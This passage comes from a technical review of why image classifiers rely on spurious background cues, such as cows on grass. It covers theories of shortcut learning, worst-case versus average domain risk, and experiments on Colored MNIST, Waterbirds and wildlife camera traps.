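| 1,000,000 | 13.48 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

Throughout training, the background weight rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 0.87, the weight it would get under this loss if the background were the only cue. Its influence fades only because the shape weight keeps growing, in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. Halving the ratio of background weight to shape weight from 0.13 to 0.06 therefore takes a thousand times as much training. The background's influence fades even more slowly when the correlation is stronger. At t = 1,000, the ratio is 0.10 for p = 0.8, 0.17 for p = 0.9 and 0.43 for p = 0.99.

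The second theorem extends this to every easy task without a geometric skew. The background's contribution to the score, divided by the shape's, shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. The constant of proportionality is zero at p = 0.5 and grows with p.

The leftover weight on the background causes no errors on the four points, because w_s is always larger than w_b. This holds even in a domain where p = 0. The ratio in the table is the shape value below which the model labels a cow on sand a "camel". This mechanism, which the paper calls a statistical skew, therefore leads to errors only if the new domain has animals that are harder to see, or backgrounds that are more vivid, than those in training.

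Nagarajan and colleagues used duplicate pictures to separate the effect of the average loss from the geometric mechanism, because a duplicate changes the average loss but adds no new condition to the maximum-margin problem. They took 30,000 MNIST digits and used each twice, once with a background that matched the label and once with the opposite background. Then they duplicated the matching pictures until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. A network trained on the resulting 330,000 pictures lost more accuracy when the background was changed at test time than one trained on the balanced 60,000. They found the same with a ResNet on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 distinct photographs.

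But the ResNet trained on balanced CIFAR-10 data wasn't fully robust either, although its data had neither skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect other causes, specific to how neural networks learn.

### Is the background simply easier to learn?

One possible explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to use the simplest feature that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces needed in a boundary that separates the labels as well as that feature allows. In the paper's example of telling white swans from bears, colour needs only about one straight piece and is right except for polar bears, while shape can be right almost always but needs a much more complicated boundary.

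In one experiment, researchers built pictures by stacking an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four types of network reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the photographs at random did not change their answers, but replacing the digits reduced them to guessing. One of the four networks scored 95.4% when it had only the cars and trucks, so the photographs were not too hard to learn from.

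However, no training picture in that experiment paired a zero with a truck, so nothing in the data counted against using the digit alone, whereas cows on sand do count against using the grass. Shah and colleagues ran a more similar test on artificial numerical data, where one simple feature could predict the label 95% of the time and several complex ones could predict it perfectly. Networks of six sizes all relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, though the same networks scored 100% when that feature was missing. With the feature present, their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had also fitted most of the exceptions, presumably one by one.

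This account differs from the geometric one on whether training leads to the widest possible margin between the labels. If it did, a network would combine simple and complex features, because together they separate the examples by a greater distance. Shah and colleagues prove that, on a simplified version of their data, a network with one hidden layer after a few steps classifies almost perfectly with nearly all its weight on the simple feature. The proof doesn't cover much longer training. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and a proof for one-hidden-layer networks.

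Applying this to cows assumes that grass is a simpler feature than a cow's shape. Shah and colleagues state this as a hypothesis ("spurious features are *simple*"). It's plausible for a green field, which can be detected from the picture's average colour, but less plausible for telling apart two kinds of woodland. The mechanisms that Nagarajan and colleagues describe don't depend on this assumption, because in their tasks a single straight boundary can separate the classes by shape as well as by background.

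*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows how learning a simple feature first can suppress a more complex one. In its model, the label depends on whether two inputs are equal. Neither input predicts the label alone, so a network has to learn the combination. A third input, the counterpart of the background, matches the label most of the time. The paper proves that training picks up the third input first and exponentially fast. The examples that the third input fits then have large margins and contribute little to further learning, and the combination stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and to 0% on the rest. This happens even with enough data to learn the combination if the third input were absent.

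The full theorem holds only if the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, such as the 15% in the running example, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence of a milder outcome, in which the network eventually learns the combination but also keeps the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed a similar order on a version of Colored MNIST, where the network learned colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later. Random noise in the pictures increased the reliance on colour, and computing each step from a smaller batch of pictures reduced it. Their theory predicts that steps computed from all the data favour the shortcut, while steps from small batches favour the digit. It assumes that the network already has separate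 parts for colour and digit, but their existence is much of what needs explaining. The theory also fits poorly with the result on equal and different inputs, where the shortcut still wins when training uses batches, although those batches have to be very large.

### Large networks and memorised exceptions

A network with enough parameters to fit every training picture is *overparameterised*. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that such a network can learn "grass means cow" and memorise the individual cows on sand, using accidental details of those pictures that don't help it classify new ones.

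Sagawa and colleagues explain why a model would rely on the background by counting the pictures it must memorise. Memorising a picture takes extra weight, and training leads towards solutions with a small norm. In a linear model with many random "noise" inputs, they prove that the squared norm of a solution based on the background need only grow with the number of exceptions, the pictures where the background misleads. For any solution based on the object, it grows with the total number of pictures, because the object in their model is a noisy cue that misleads in a fixed share of all cases.

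For the 2,000 pooled pictures, a network that uses the background has to memorise the 300 exceptions. With a shape rule that is right 75% of the time, it would have to memorise 500 pictures, so using the background takes less memorisation. If the shape is always right, there is nothing to memorise, and from these counts alone we would expect a large network to use the shape. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore regard the account as incomplete. Their own argument covers this case, because a network needs extra weight to fit a barely visible cow even though the cow's shape points to the right answer.

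Sagawa and colleagues varied the size of the model while training on a reweighted loss, in which every group counts equally. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the models had to tell blond hair from other hair, and blond men were the rare group. The smallest network's worst-group test error was 25.6%. The largest networks made no training errors, yet their worst-group test error was above 60%. On Waterbirds, a set of birds on land and water backgrounds, worst-group error rose from 26.6% for a small model to at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit all the training data. Average error fell as the models grew.

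Sagawa and colleagues used artificial data to confirm that the spurious feature was responsible. With 90% of examples in the majority, worst-group error rose from 28.5% to about 55% as the model grew. This increase disappeared when they replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

But size can't be the main reason ordinary training fails. Sagawa and colleagues found that without the reweighting, small and large models alike had poor worst-group accuracy. When training minimises the average loss, a small model can get the exceptions wrong with little effect on that loss, and a large one can memorise them.

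The explanations make different predictions about whether it would help to show a network its 150 cows on sand more often. If the problem is the leftover weight from early training, repetition should help, because that weight depends on the proportions. If the problem is geometric, repetition shouldn't help a model that trains for long enough, because only different cows on sand would add new conditions. Reweighting affects the loss in much the same way as repetition, and the large CelebA networks still failed on more than 60% of their worst group with it. The larger problem in those networks was therefore probably that a few exceptions are easy to memorise, although the MNIST experiment with copies shows that proportions matter too. Simplicity bias gives a less definite prediction. In the artificial test by Shah and colleagues, networks kept to the simple feature even though 5% of the examples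 required another, but the theory for equal and different inputs suggests that a fixed share of exceptions may eventually be enough to change this.

More pictures of every kind would also change how much the background helps. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses empirical risk minimization (ERM) for regression, where the output is a number, and proves a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and in-domain test loss. With limited data, using the background can therefore improve performance on new data like the training data.

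### Is the training objective to blame?

In all these accounts, the network learns to predict the label from the picture, and it has little left to learn from a cow on grass once the grass has produced a confident "cow". Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed that objective. A *generative classifier* learns how probable each picture is given its label, p(picture | label). To classify a new picture, it applies Bayes' rule and chooses the label with the largest value of

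p(picture | label) × p(label)

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and had the model estimate that noise twice, once given the label "cow" and once given the label "camel". They repeated this 100 times with different noise and chose the label with the smaller average error.

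A generative classifier using Bayes' rule would compute the same probabilities as an ordinary classifier if both had learned the data perfectly, so it would also rely on the grass in blurry pictures. The generative classifier is expected to do better when learning is imperfect, because it models the whole picture and so has to account for the cow's pixels as well as the grass.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on five standard tests, training all the classifiers from scratch. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Shifted" means the worst group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments (online comments that may be toxic), a new hospital for Camelyon (tissue slides), and the worst region in a later period for FMoW (satellite pictures).

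| Test | ERM, in-domain | ERM, shifted | Generative, in-domain | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifts, and by a very large margin on Waterbirds. On CelebA, the simpler method of training an ordinary classifier with equal numbers from each class also achieved most of the gain, reaching 68.9%. On CivilComments, the generative classifiers gained eight points on the worst group but lost almost eleven points in-domain.

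The models in the image comparisons differ in more than their training objective. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary network had 26 million, though larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion model also worked on a compressed version of each picture, produced by a network already trained on other images. When Li and colleagues replaced this with a simple compression computed from each test's own training data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still almost twice the figure for ERM, but a sizeable part of the original result seems to depend on the compression. On Camelyon, the simple compression did better than the original one, at 93.8%.

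The cleanest test of the training objective uses text. On CivilComments, Li and colleagues trained the same type and size of network in three ways. Training it to predict the label from the comment gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Training it to predict the words as well, without being given the label, gave 35.4%. Training it to predict the words given the label, which makes it a generative classifier, gave 61.4%. The gain therefore came from modelling the words given the label, not from modelling the words alone. Li and colleagues also measured how strongly individual comments affected the weights during training. In the ordinary classifier, the effect of majority comments soon vanished, which fits accounts of early shortcut learning. In the generative classifier, the effect stayed about the same for majority and minority comments and even grew slightly.

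This is good evidence that the objective contributes to the problem, at least in text. But changing it takes a lot of computation. With two labels and 100 noise samples for each, a diffusion model has to run 200 times to classify one picture, and Li and colleagues say the method currently requires too much computation to be practical.

The generative approach is not always more robust. Li and colleagues compared two linear methods on artificial data with one reliable feature, one spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. Logistic regression, which converges to the maximum-margin classifier, put substantial weight on the spurious feature until it had thousands of examples. A simple generative method put almost none on it after 16 examples. But when they made the reliable feature noisier, so that on its own it would be right about 95% of the time instead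 of practically always, the generative method did worse than logistic regression, both in-domain and on examples where the spurious feature didn't match the label.

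## Why the worst unseen domain can lie far from the available data

Training determines how much a classifier relies on the background, but the errors this causes depend on where people use it. The background rule has an accuracy of p in any domain, so its error rate is 1 − p, which is 20% in the first country, 10% in the second and 100% in a domain with p = 0.

Arjovsky and colleagues write the worst-case risk of a classifier f as

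R_worst(f) = max R_e(f), over all domains e in the set of possible domains

where R_e(f) is the risk of f in domain e. Builders can't measure this quantity, because most of the possible domains supplied no data. They can only measure the maximum over the training domains. In the blurry version of the running example, where the shape is right 75% of the time, the two maxima rank the rules differently:

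| Rule | First country | Second country | Worst training domain | Worst domain for any p from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 20% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Shape only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A builder who judges each rule by its performance on its worst training domain therefore picks the background rule, as does one who judges by average performance across the training domains.

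### Mixtures of the training domains

The builder might prepare for new countries by considering mixtures of the old ones. If 30% of the pictures come from the first country and 70% from the second, the background agreement is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.87, and the background rule errs on 13% of them. Such a mixture is a *convex combination*, meaning its weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Risk is an average over pictures, so the risk on a mixture is the average of the two countries' risks with the same weights. An average lies between its smallest and largest members, so the background rule's error stays between 10% and 20% on every mixture of the two countries.

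Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) state the general result in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that, for any classifier, the worst mixture is one of the training domains. Guarding against the infinitely many mixtures is therefore no harder and no more useful than guarding against the few domains in the data. Arjovsky and colleagues report that, under some technical conditions, a classifier trained to guard against the worst training domain also satisfies the conditions for a minimum of some weighted average of the training errors. In effect, this is ERM with different weights on the domains. No weights would help in the table above, because the background rule beats the shape rule in both countries.

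Experiments support this. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) trained a network on Colored MNIST using group DRO, a method that optimizes performance on the worst mixture of the training domains. Its accuracy in the reversed domain was 22.3%, compared with 17.1% for ERM.

### Weights of 9 and −8

To get from the two countries to p = 0, at least one weight has to be negative. In an *affine combination*, the weights still add up to 1 but may be below zero. Give the first country a weight of 9 and the second a weight of −8, and the agreement becomes

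9 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.9 = 0

The same weights apply to each group of pictures. Cows on grass make up 40% of the pictures in the first country and 45% in the second, and 9 × 40% − 8 × 45% = 0%. Cows on sand make up 10% and 5%, and 9 × 10% − 8 × 5% = 50%. The result is a possible domain, half cows on sand and half camels on grass. The background rule's error there is 9 × 20% − 8 × 10% = 100%, which is correct because the rule misclassifies both groups.

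Going one step further, to weights of 10 and −9, gives impossible values. The share of cows on grass becomes 10 × 40% − 9 × 45% = −5%, and the background rule's "error rate" becomes 110%. Krueger and colleagues call the result a quasiprobability distribution because the shares still add up to 1 but some are negative.

Their objective, minimax risk extrapolation, is the highest risk over all affine combinations whose weights are no lower than some limit λ_min:

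R_MM-REx(f) = max Σ λ_e R_e(f), where Σ λ_e = 1 and every λ_e ≥ λ_min

= (1 − m λ_min) max R_e(f) + λ_min Σ R_e(f)

Here m is the number of training domains. The second line follows because the maximum occurs when every domain except the worst has the lowest allowed weight and the worst has the rest. For two domains and λ_min ≤ 0, it simplifies to the larger risk plus |λ_min| times the gap between the two risks. With λ_min = −8, the background rule gets 20% + 8 × 10% = 100%. The shape rule has equal risk in both domains, so it stays at 25%. The two rules tie at λ_min = −0.5, which corresponds to a hypothetical country with p = 0.75.

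*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) uses a similar family of objectives, with a parameter that controls the strength of the extrapolation. One setting weights all the training domains equally, which gives ERM. Setting the parameter to zero gives the loss on the worst mixture of the training domains. Values above zero amplify the differences between those domains.

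Krueger and colleagues also argue that a new domain will usually lie outside the mixtures, because domains differ in many respects at once, and a new point in many dimensions is very unlikely to be a mixture of the old ones. In the cow example, a new country would have to lie between the first two in backgrounds, breeds, seasons, cameras and everything else, and by matching proportions. A new domain needn't be far outside the mixtures, though.

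### A direction without a size

The builders can tell from the difference between 80% and 90% that the agreement can change, but not how far. Suppose that in one world p lies between 0.75 and 0.95 everywhere, because farmers keep cattle where grass grows, and that in another it can take any value. Both worlds could have produced the same 2,000 pictures, but the background rule's worst-case error is 25% in the first and 100% in the second.

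Krueger and colleagues explicitly assume that later domains will vary in the same ways as the training domains, but possibly by more. The model's builders set λ_min to choose how much larger a shift to prepare for, and that choice requires knowledge from outside the images.

The domain at p = 0 would be just as real if the gap between the countries were small. With agreements of 80% and 81%, reaching it would take weights of 81 and −80. If both countries had 85%, every combination would also have 85%, and the data would contain no sign of the risk. Large weights also magnify sampling error. With 1,000 pictures per country, the measured error rates of the background rule are accurate to about one percentage point (one standard error), but the extrapolated error rate at p = 0 is accurate only to about 14 points.

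When several features vary, one λ_min has to serve for all of them, which creates a further difficulty. Krueger and colleagues describe four training domains with two yes-or-no features. The first feature is present in 40% or 60% of cases, the second in 10% or 90%, and the four domains cover every pairing. They draw the set of extrapolated domains for λ_min = −0.5. Calculating the corners of that set gives a range of 20% to 80% for the first feature and −70% to 170% for the second. The second feature, which varied a lot in training, already reaches impossible percentages, while the first, which varied little, extends only 20 points beyond its training range at either end. If a feature that varied little in training is the one that collapses in a new country, this extrapolation gives little protection.

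### A regression in which the error has no limit

A classifier can't be wrong more than 100% of the time, which puts a ceiling on the damage in the cow example. There is no ceiling when the output is a number and the loss is the squared error. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and a quantity Y to predict:

- X₁ = random noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + fresh noise with variance σ²
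- X₂ = Y + fresh noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y and corresponds to the animal's shape. X₂ is an effect of Y and corresponds to the background. The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares fit gives these weights:

| Inputs used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

A fit that uses both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). Only the fit that uses X₁ alone is the same in both domains.

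ERM on equal amounts of data from the two domains, where the variance averages 15, gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. This pooled rule has a mean squared error of 0.92 in the first domain and 0.96 in the second, while the rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone has errors of 10 and 20. Anyone comparing the two rules on the available data would therefore reject the stable one, which uses only X₁.

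Suppose that in a new domain, a broken instrument fixes X₂ at one million. The pooled rule's predictions are then off by about 940,000, and its mean squared error is about 880 billion. Reducing the weight on X₂ to 0.001 still leaves the predictions off by about 1,000. In general, a weight a on X₂ adds a²c² to the error when X₂ is stuck at c. If c can be any number, this term has no upper limit unless a is exactly zero. The weight on X₁ has to be exactly 1, because a new domain may also contain enormous values of X₁. So the rule "predict X₁" is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk.

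That conclusion depends on which domains count as possible. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change in how X₁ and X₂ arise, subject to three conditions. No variable causes itself, even indirectly, the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the noise in Y stays within a finite range. Without the last condition, even the stable rule would have an infinite worst-case risk, because its error is the variance of that noise.

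The best rule changes if the set of possible domains is narrower. If a new domain can shift X₂ by at most D units and σ² is at most 20, the worst-case error is lowest when the weight on X₂ is 20/(21 + D²). This weight is 0.95 for D = 0, 0.8 for D = 2 and 0.17 for D = 10. The training data can't determine D, because neither training domain includes a separate shift in X₂.

The two training domains differ only in σ², and that change alone barely affects the pooled rule, whose error stays between 0.88 and 0.96 for every σ² from 0 to 20. The only sign of a problem is that the best weight on X₂ moves from 0.91 to 0.95, which a comparison of risks would miss. The pooled rule's risks differ by 0.04 and the stable rule's by 10, so an objective that penalises the gap between risks favours the pooled rule. The rule that predicts Y by X₂ alone has no gap at all, because its error is exactly 1 in both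 domains. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach performs poorly when some domains are noisier than others.

### A background that nobody photographed

In the running example, neither country's pictures contain any snow. The share of snow is therefore zero in every weighted combination of the two countries (for example, 9 × 0 − 8 × 0 = 0), so no combination includes a cow on snow. A classifier that answers "camel" whenever it detects snow has the same risk in every combination as an otherwise identical classifier that doesn't.

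In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) work out how well any method could do in such a case. They use a linear model in which each domain shifts the inputs in certain directions. The training data determine how the target depends on the inputs only along the directions that shifted during training. Along the other directions, many relations fit the data equally well. So they evaluate a method by its largest expected error across both the possible domains and all the relations that could have produced the training data.

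Shifts in unseen directions then add a term to the worst-case error:

γ (C + b)²

Here γ limits the mean squared size of the shift in any unseen direction, C limits how strongly the target may depend on those directions, and b is the size of the model's weights on them. When γ is large, the best model has b = 0, which Kostin and colleagues describe as abstaining. When γ is smaller, the best model keeps some weight on those directions, because inputs in those directions still help on data like the training data.

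Abstaining still leaves a term of γC², because the target itself may move with the shift, and the predictions of a model that ignores the shift won't move with it. The lowest achievable worst-case error levels off as shifts in familiar directions get stronger, but in unfamiliar directions it grows in proportion to γ. No training method can avoid this growth, though a poor one can make it steeper.

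The proof covers linear models with squared error, but Kostin and colleagues also ran a test on gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from three related genes. The training data came from undisturbed cells and from cells in which one of the three related genes had been knocked out. When the test cells had only the knockout seen in training, methods designed to resist stronger versions of the training shifts did best. As the share of cells with other knockouts rose, those methods fell behind the one that allowed for shifts in unseen directions.

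### What one reversed domain changes

If the trouble is that the data lack a certain kind of variation, supplying it should help. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, tried this on Colored MNIST. They hid the domain with 10% colour agreement and trained on the others, once with an extra domain that resembled the existing ones and once with an extra domain in which the correlation was reversed. The last two columns show accuracy in the hidden domain, in per cent:

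| Colour agreement in the training domains | Average agreement | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 16.3 | 36.4 |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | 52.6 | 71.4 |

The log-odds calculation predicts the pattern for ERM. The digit is right 75% of the time, so colour is the better predictor when its average agreement is 80%, but not when it is 63%. But ERM's 52.6% is well below the 75% that the digit would give, so colour must still have influenced the network. For group DRO, the domain with 70% agreement should already make a difference, because colour is wrong there 30% of the time and the digit only 25%. This may explain the rise to 36.4%.

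Including the reversed domain also puts the hidden domain much closer to the training data. Combining domains with 90% and 80% agreement to reach 10% requires weights of −7 and 8. With 90% and 70%, the weights are −3 and 4. With 90% and 20%, they are only about −0.14 and 1.14.

Salaudeen and Koyejo also hid each of the other domains in turn. With the 70% domain in the data, ERM scored between 72.8% and 74.7% on three of the hidden domains and 16.3% on the fourth. With the reversed domain instead, it scored between 52.6% and 67.0% on all four. Its worst score was then close to its median, but partly because the median fell. Group DRO had a higher median and a worst score closer to it, with all four scores between 69.7% and 72.0%.

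These figures are optimistic, because Salaudeen and Koyejo chose among trained models using held-out pictures from the hidden domain, which people building a classifier would not normally have. The comparison between the rows is still fair, since all of them had the same advantage. They suspect that many standard benchmarks resemble the last row more than the first, with a hidden domain close to a mixture of the training domains, and that this is why ERM does as well on them as more elaborate methods.

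### Who decides which domains are possible?

No classifier can work in every conceivable domain, so somebody has to decide which domains count as possible. Krueger and colleagues point out that this decision encodes the builders' assumptions about what the classifier may meet. In the blurry running example, the choice of rule depends on the lowest p considered possible. The background rule has the lower worst-case error if that p is above 0.75, and the shape rule does if it is below.

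Considering a very broad set of possible domains has a drawback. Arjovsky and colleagues include even hypothetical domains in which the Sun is switched off. This helps identify relations that would hold under any conditions, but a farmer with a camera in a field may reasonably want a classifier that uses the grass.

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that worst-case aims are "often unnecessarily conservative". People adopt these aims to get a guarantee that holds in every domain, not because they expect an adversary to choose the next one. Yet many papers test their methods on a single domain chosen to be difficult, as an adversary would choose it.

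The main alternative treats domains as random draws. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) assume that the training domains are sampled from a distribution over domains, and aim for a low average risk over new draws from it. A new country then plays the same role as a new picture in ordinary learning theory. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) likewise treats the training domains as sample points and future domains as unseen test points.

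The sample of countries is usually tiny. For losses between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average risk in new domains. It consists of the training error, terms for the complexity of the model, and sampling terms, one of which depends only on the number of domains n. At 90% confidence, that term is 3√(ln 40/(2n)). For two countries it equals 2.9, so the bound is useless, because the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 1,660 countries, and adding pictures from the same two countries doesn't reduce it.

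They also convert the average into a statement about most domains. With probability at least 1 − κ, the risk in a newly drawn domain is no more than

average risk + √((1 − κ)/κ) × standard deviation of the risk between domains

If our two countries showed the true average and spread, the background rule would have an average error of 15% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Its error would be at most 30% in nine domains out of ten and at most 65% in 99 out of 100. For 999 out of 1,000, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it provides no guarantee. An invariant rule has a standard deviation of zero, so its average and worst-case risks are equal. But Li and colleagues warn that a small spread among the training domains doesn't ensure a small spread among all domains, and we can hardly estimate the spread among all domains from two countries.

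Li and colleagues' worst-case bound rises and falls with their average-case bound, so they infer that a strategy for reducing one kind of error should also reduce the other. This is reasonable for their purpose, deciding how complex a model to allow, but it doesn't hold for the choice between shape and background. In the earlier example of nine domains with p = 0.85 and a tenth with p = 0.1, the background rule has the lower average error, but its worst-case error is 90%.

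*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes minimising a quantile of the risk over domains as a compromise. A builder who wants good results in 90% of those ten domains would choose the background rule, which has an error of 15% in nine of them, but one who wants 95% would have to count the tenth domain and choose the shape. Setting the percentage again requires judging how much failure is tolerable, and a high quantile is no easier to estimate from two countries than a spread.

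Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the single test with a long series of tests. In each round, a learner commits to a model, an adversary picks a weighting of a fixed set of domains, and the learner can then adjust. The learner is scored by comparing its total loss with that of the best single model in hindsight. Under their assumptions, no method can beat ERM or a noisy version of it on either mixtures or extrapolations, although extrapolation requires far more computation. The result is more useful to builders who can retrain after every failure than to those whose classifier has to work the first time it is used in a new country.

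### Bounding the worst case with a causal diagram

If the set of domains has to come from knowledge of the subject, a causal diagram can record that knowledge precisely. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A mark on a variable means that the process producing it may differ between a training domain and the new one, while an unmarked variable arises in the same way in both. They use the diagram and the training data to calculate the highest error that a given classifier could have in any new domain consistent with them.

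For the blurry cows and camels, the diagram has an arrow from the label to the shape as the program reads it, and another from the label to the background. Only the background has a mark. The calculation then has three steps:

1. List every way in which the background could depend on the label. There are four: always the usual background, always the opposite one, always grass, or always sand. Any process that produces backgrounds is equivalent to some set of probabilities for these four.
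2. Fix whatever the data and the diagram determine. The model of each training country has to reproduce the pictures from that country, and the new domain has to share the unmarked processes, including the one behind the shape readings.
3. Choose the remaining probabilities to make the classifier's error as large as possible.

The background rule reaches its maximum error of 100% when all the probability is on "opposite". The shape rule's error stays at 25% because nothing that affects it can change. With a few discrete variables, the maximum error can be found exactly. For images, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the processes with neural networks, keep the networks for unmarked processes identical across domains, and use gradient-based training to search for the domain with the highest error.

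They applied this to Colored MNIST, with colour marked and training domains in which colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time. The estimated worst-case error was about 95% for a network trained with ERM, 90% for group DRO, 65% for the invariant training method of Arjovsky and colleagues, and 25% for a network trained on grey pictures. They then used the search for training, repeatedly finding the domain that was worst for the current classifier, adding pictures from it to the training data, and retraining. The first imagined domain had an almost perfect link between colour and label, so the classifier learned to use colour. The next had the opposite link. After training on both, the classifier relied on the digit, and its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible.

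A diagram can also identify useful features that a rule of using only causes would exclude. In one artificial example, a label depends on ten causes and a hidden disturbance. A classifier that uses only the causes errs 20% of the time in every domain. A second classifier also uses an unstable trace of the disturbance. It errs 1% and 4% of the time in the two training domains, but 49% in a chosen new domain and 90% in the worst case. The best choice is a third classifier that relies on an effect of the label. It errs 3%, 5% and 4% of the time in the same three domains and about 5% in the worst case, because according to the diagram the process that produces this effect never changes.

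Jalaldoust and colleagues note that the comparison with ERM and the other methods is uneven, because those methods have no access to the diagram. The diagram is easy to draw for Colored MNIST because the people who made the dataset chose its causes. For photographs of real animals, somebody would have to decide that "background" is a variable and then where to put the marks. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of large samples, and a search that stops short of the true maximum would make a classifier look safer than it is. The marks matter most. If the diagram were drawn on the assumption that backgrounds in the new domain arise just as they do in the first country, the same calculation would give the background rule a worst-case error of 20%.

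## Measured failures in image classifiers

Most of the failures described so far come from thought experiments, coloured digits and artificial data. With photographs, it is harder to tell why a classifier fails, because a new country or camera changes the light, the distance and the mix of animals as well as the background. Some researchers accept that these factors change together and test classifiers on photographs from places not in the training data. Others change the background themselves and keep the object the same.

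### Wildlife cameras in new places

Besides the three photographs of cows, Beery and colleagues report a full experiment with camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot and which take pictures when something warm or moving passes. No photographer picks the angle or waits for good light, so a photographer's preferences can't link a species to a type of scenery. But the background at each camera hardly changes, so a classifier can easily learn to recognise the location.

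Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, in a region small enough that the plants and animals were much the same throughout. Ten cameras supplied 13,553 training pictures, taken on even days, and 15,827 test pictures, taken on odd days. Nine other cameras supplied 23,275 pictures used only for testing. The researchers used pictures from the last camera to choose between versions of the model. They trained an Inception-v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to distinguish 15 kinds of animal. They trained it once on whole pictures and once on pictures cropped to boxes that people had drawn around the animals.

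The cameras take up to five frames in a row, so the table also gives a generous score that counts a sequence as correct if the network got at least one frame right. Errors are in per cent.

| Input | Known locations | New locations | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06 | 41.04 | 21.98 | 2.2 |
| Crop | 8.14 | 19.56 | 11.42 | 2.4 |
| Whole picture, best frame | 14.92 | 28.69 | 13.77 | 1.9 |
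| Crop, best frame | 5.52 | 12.06 | 6.54 | 2.2 |

Cropping cuts the error by more than half at both kinds of location and roughly halves the difference between them. But the network still makes more than twice as many mistakes at new locations as at known ones, and the ratio is slightly higher with crops than without. Background outside the box therefore does not cause all the extra errors, because cropping would then have brought the two error rates together. New cameras also differ in lighting (some use infrared and others a white flash), height, and usual distance from the animals.

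The experiment can't separate the causes any further. A crop keeps some ground and vegetation around the animal, so the background may still contribute to the remaining gap. As in the cropping tests on ImageNet, the crop also enlarges the animal, which may itself help the classifier.

Beery and colleagues think it is unlikely that the new locations simply had more of the difficult species, because the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets. But their check doesn't rule out an effect of differences between individual cameras. If one camera mostly photographs coyotes, a network could do well there by recognising the rocks and answering "coyote". That rule would not help at a new camera, even if the species mix averaged over all nine new cameras is the same.

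More training data reduces errors at new locations, but slowly. Beery and colleagues fitted lines to the error for each species and estimate that a classifier needs 10,000 training examples to do as well at new locations as it does with 500 at known ones. On average, the lines account for only about a quarter of the variation, so the factor of twenty is rough. Inception-v3 is also an old network, and its error rates don't show how often current classifiers fail.

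Finding animals transferred to new locations better than naming their species did. Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which draw a box around each animal without identifying its species. On a standard score that penalises both missed animals and false alarms, one detector fell from 77.1 at known locations to 70.2 at new ones. Using its most confident frame from each sequence, the scores were 84.8 at known locations and 84.1 at new ones.

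### Waterbirds

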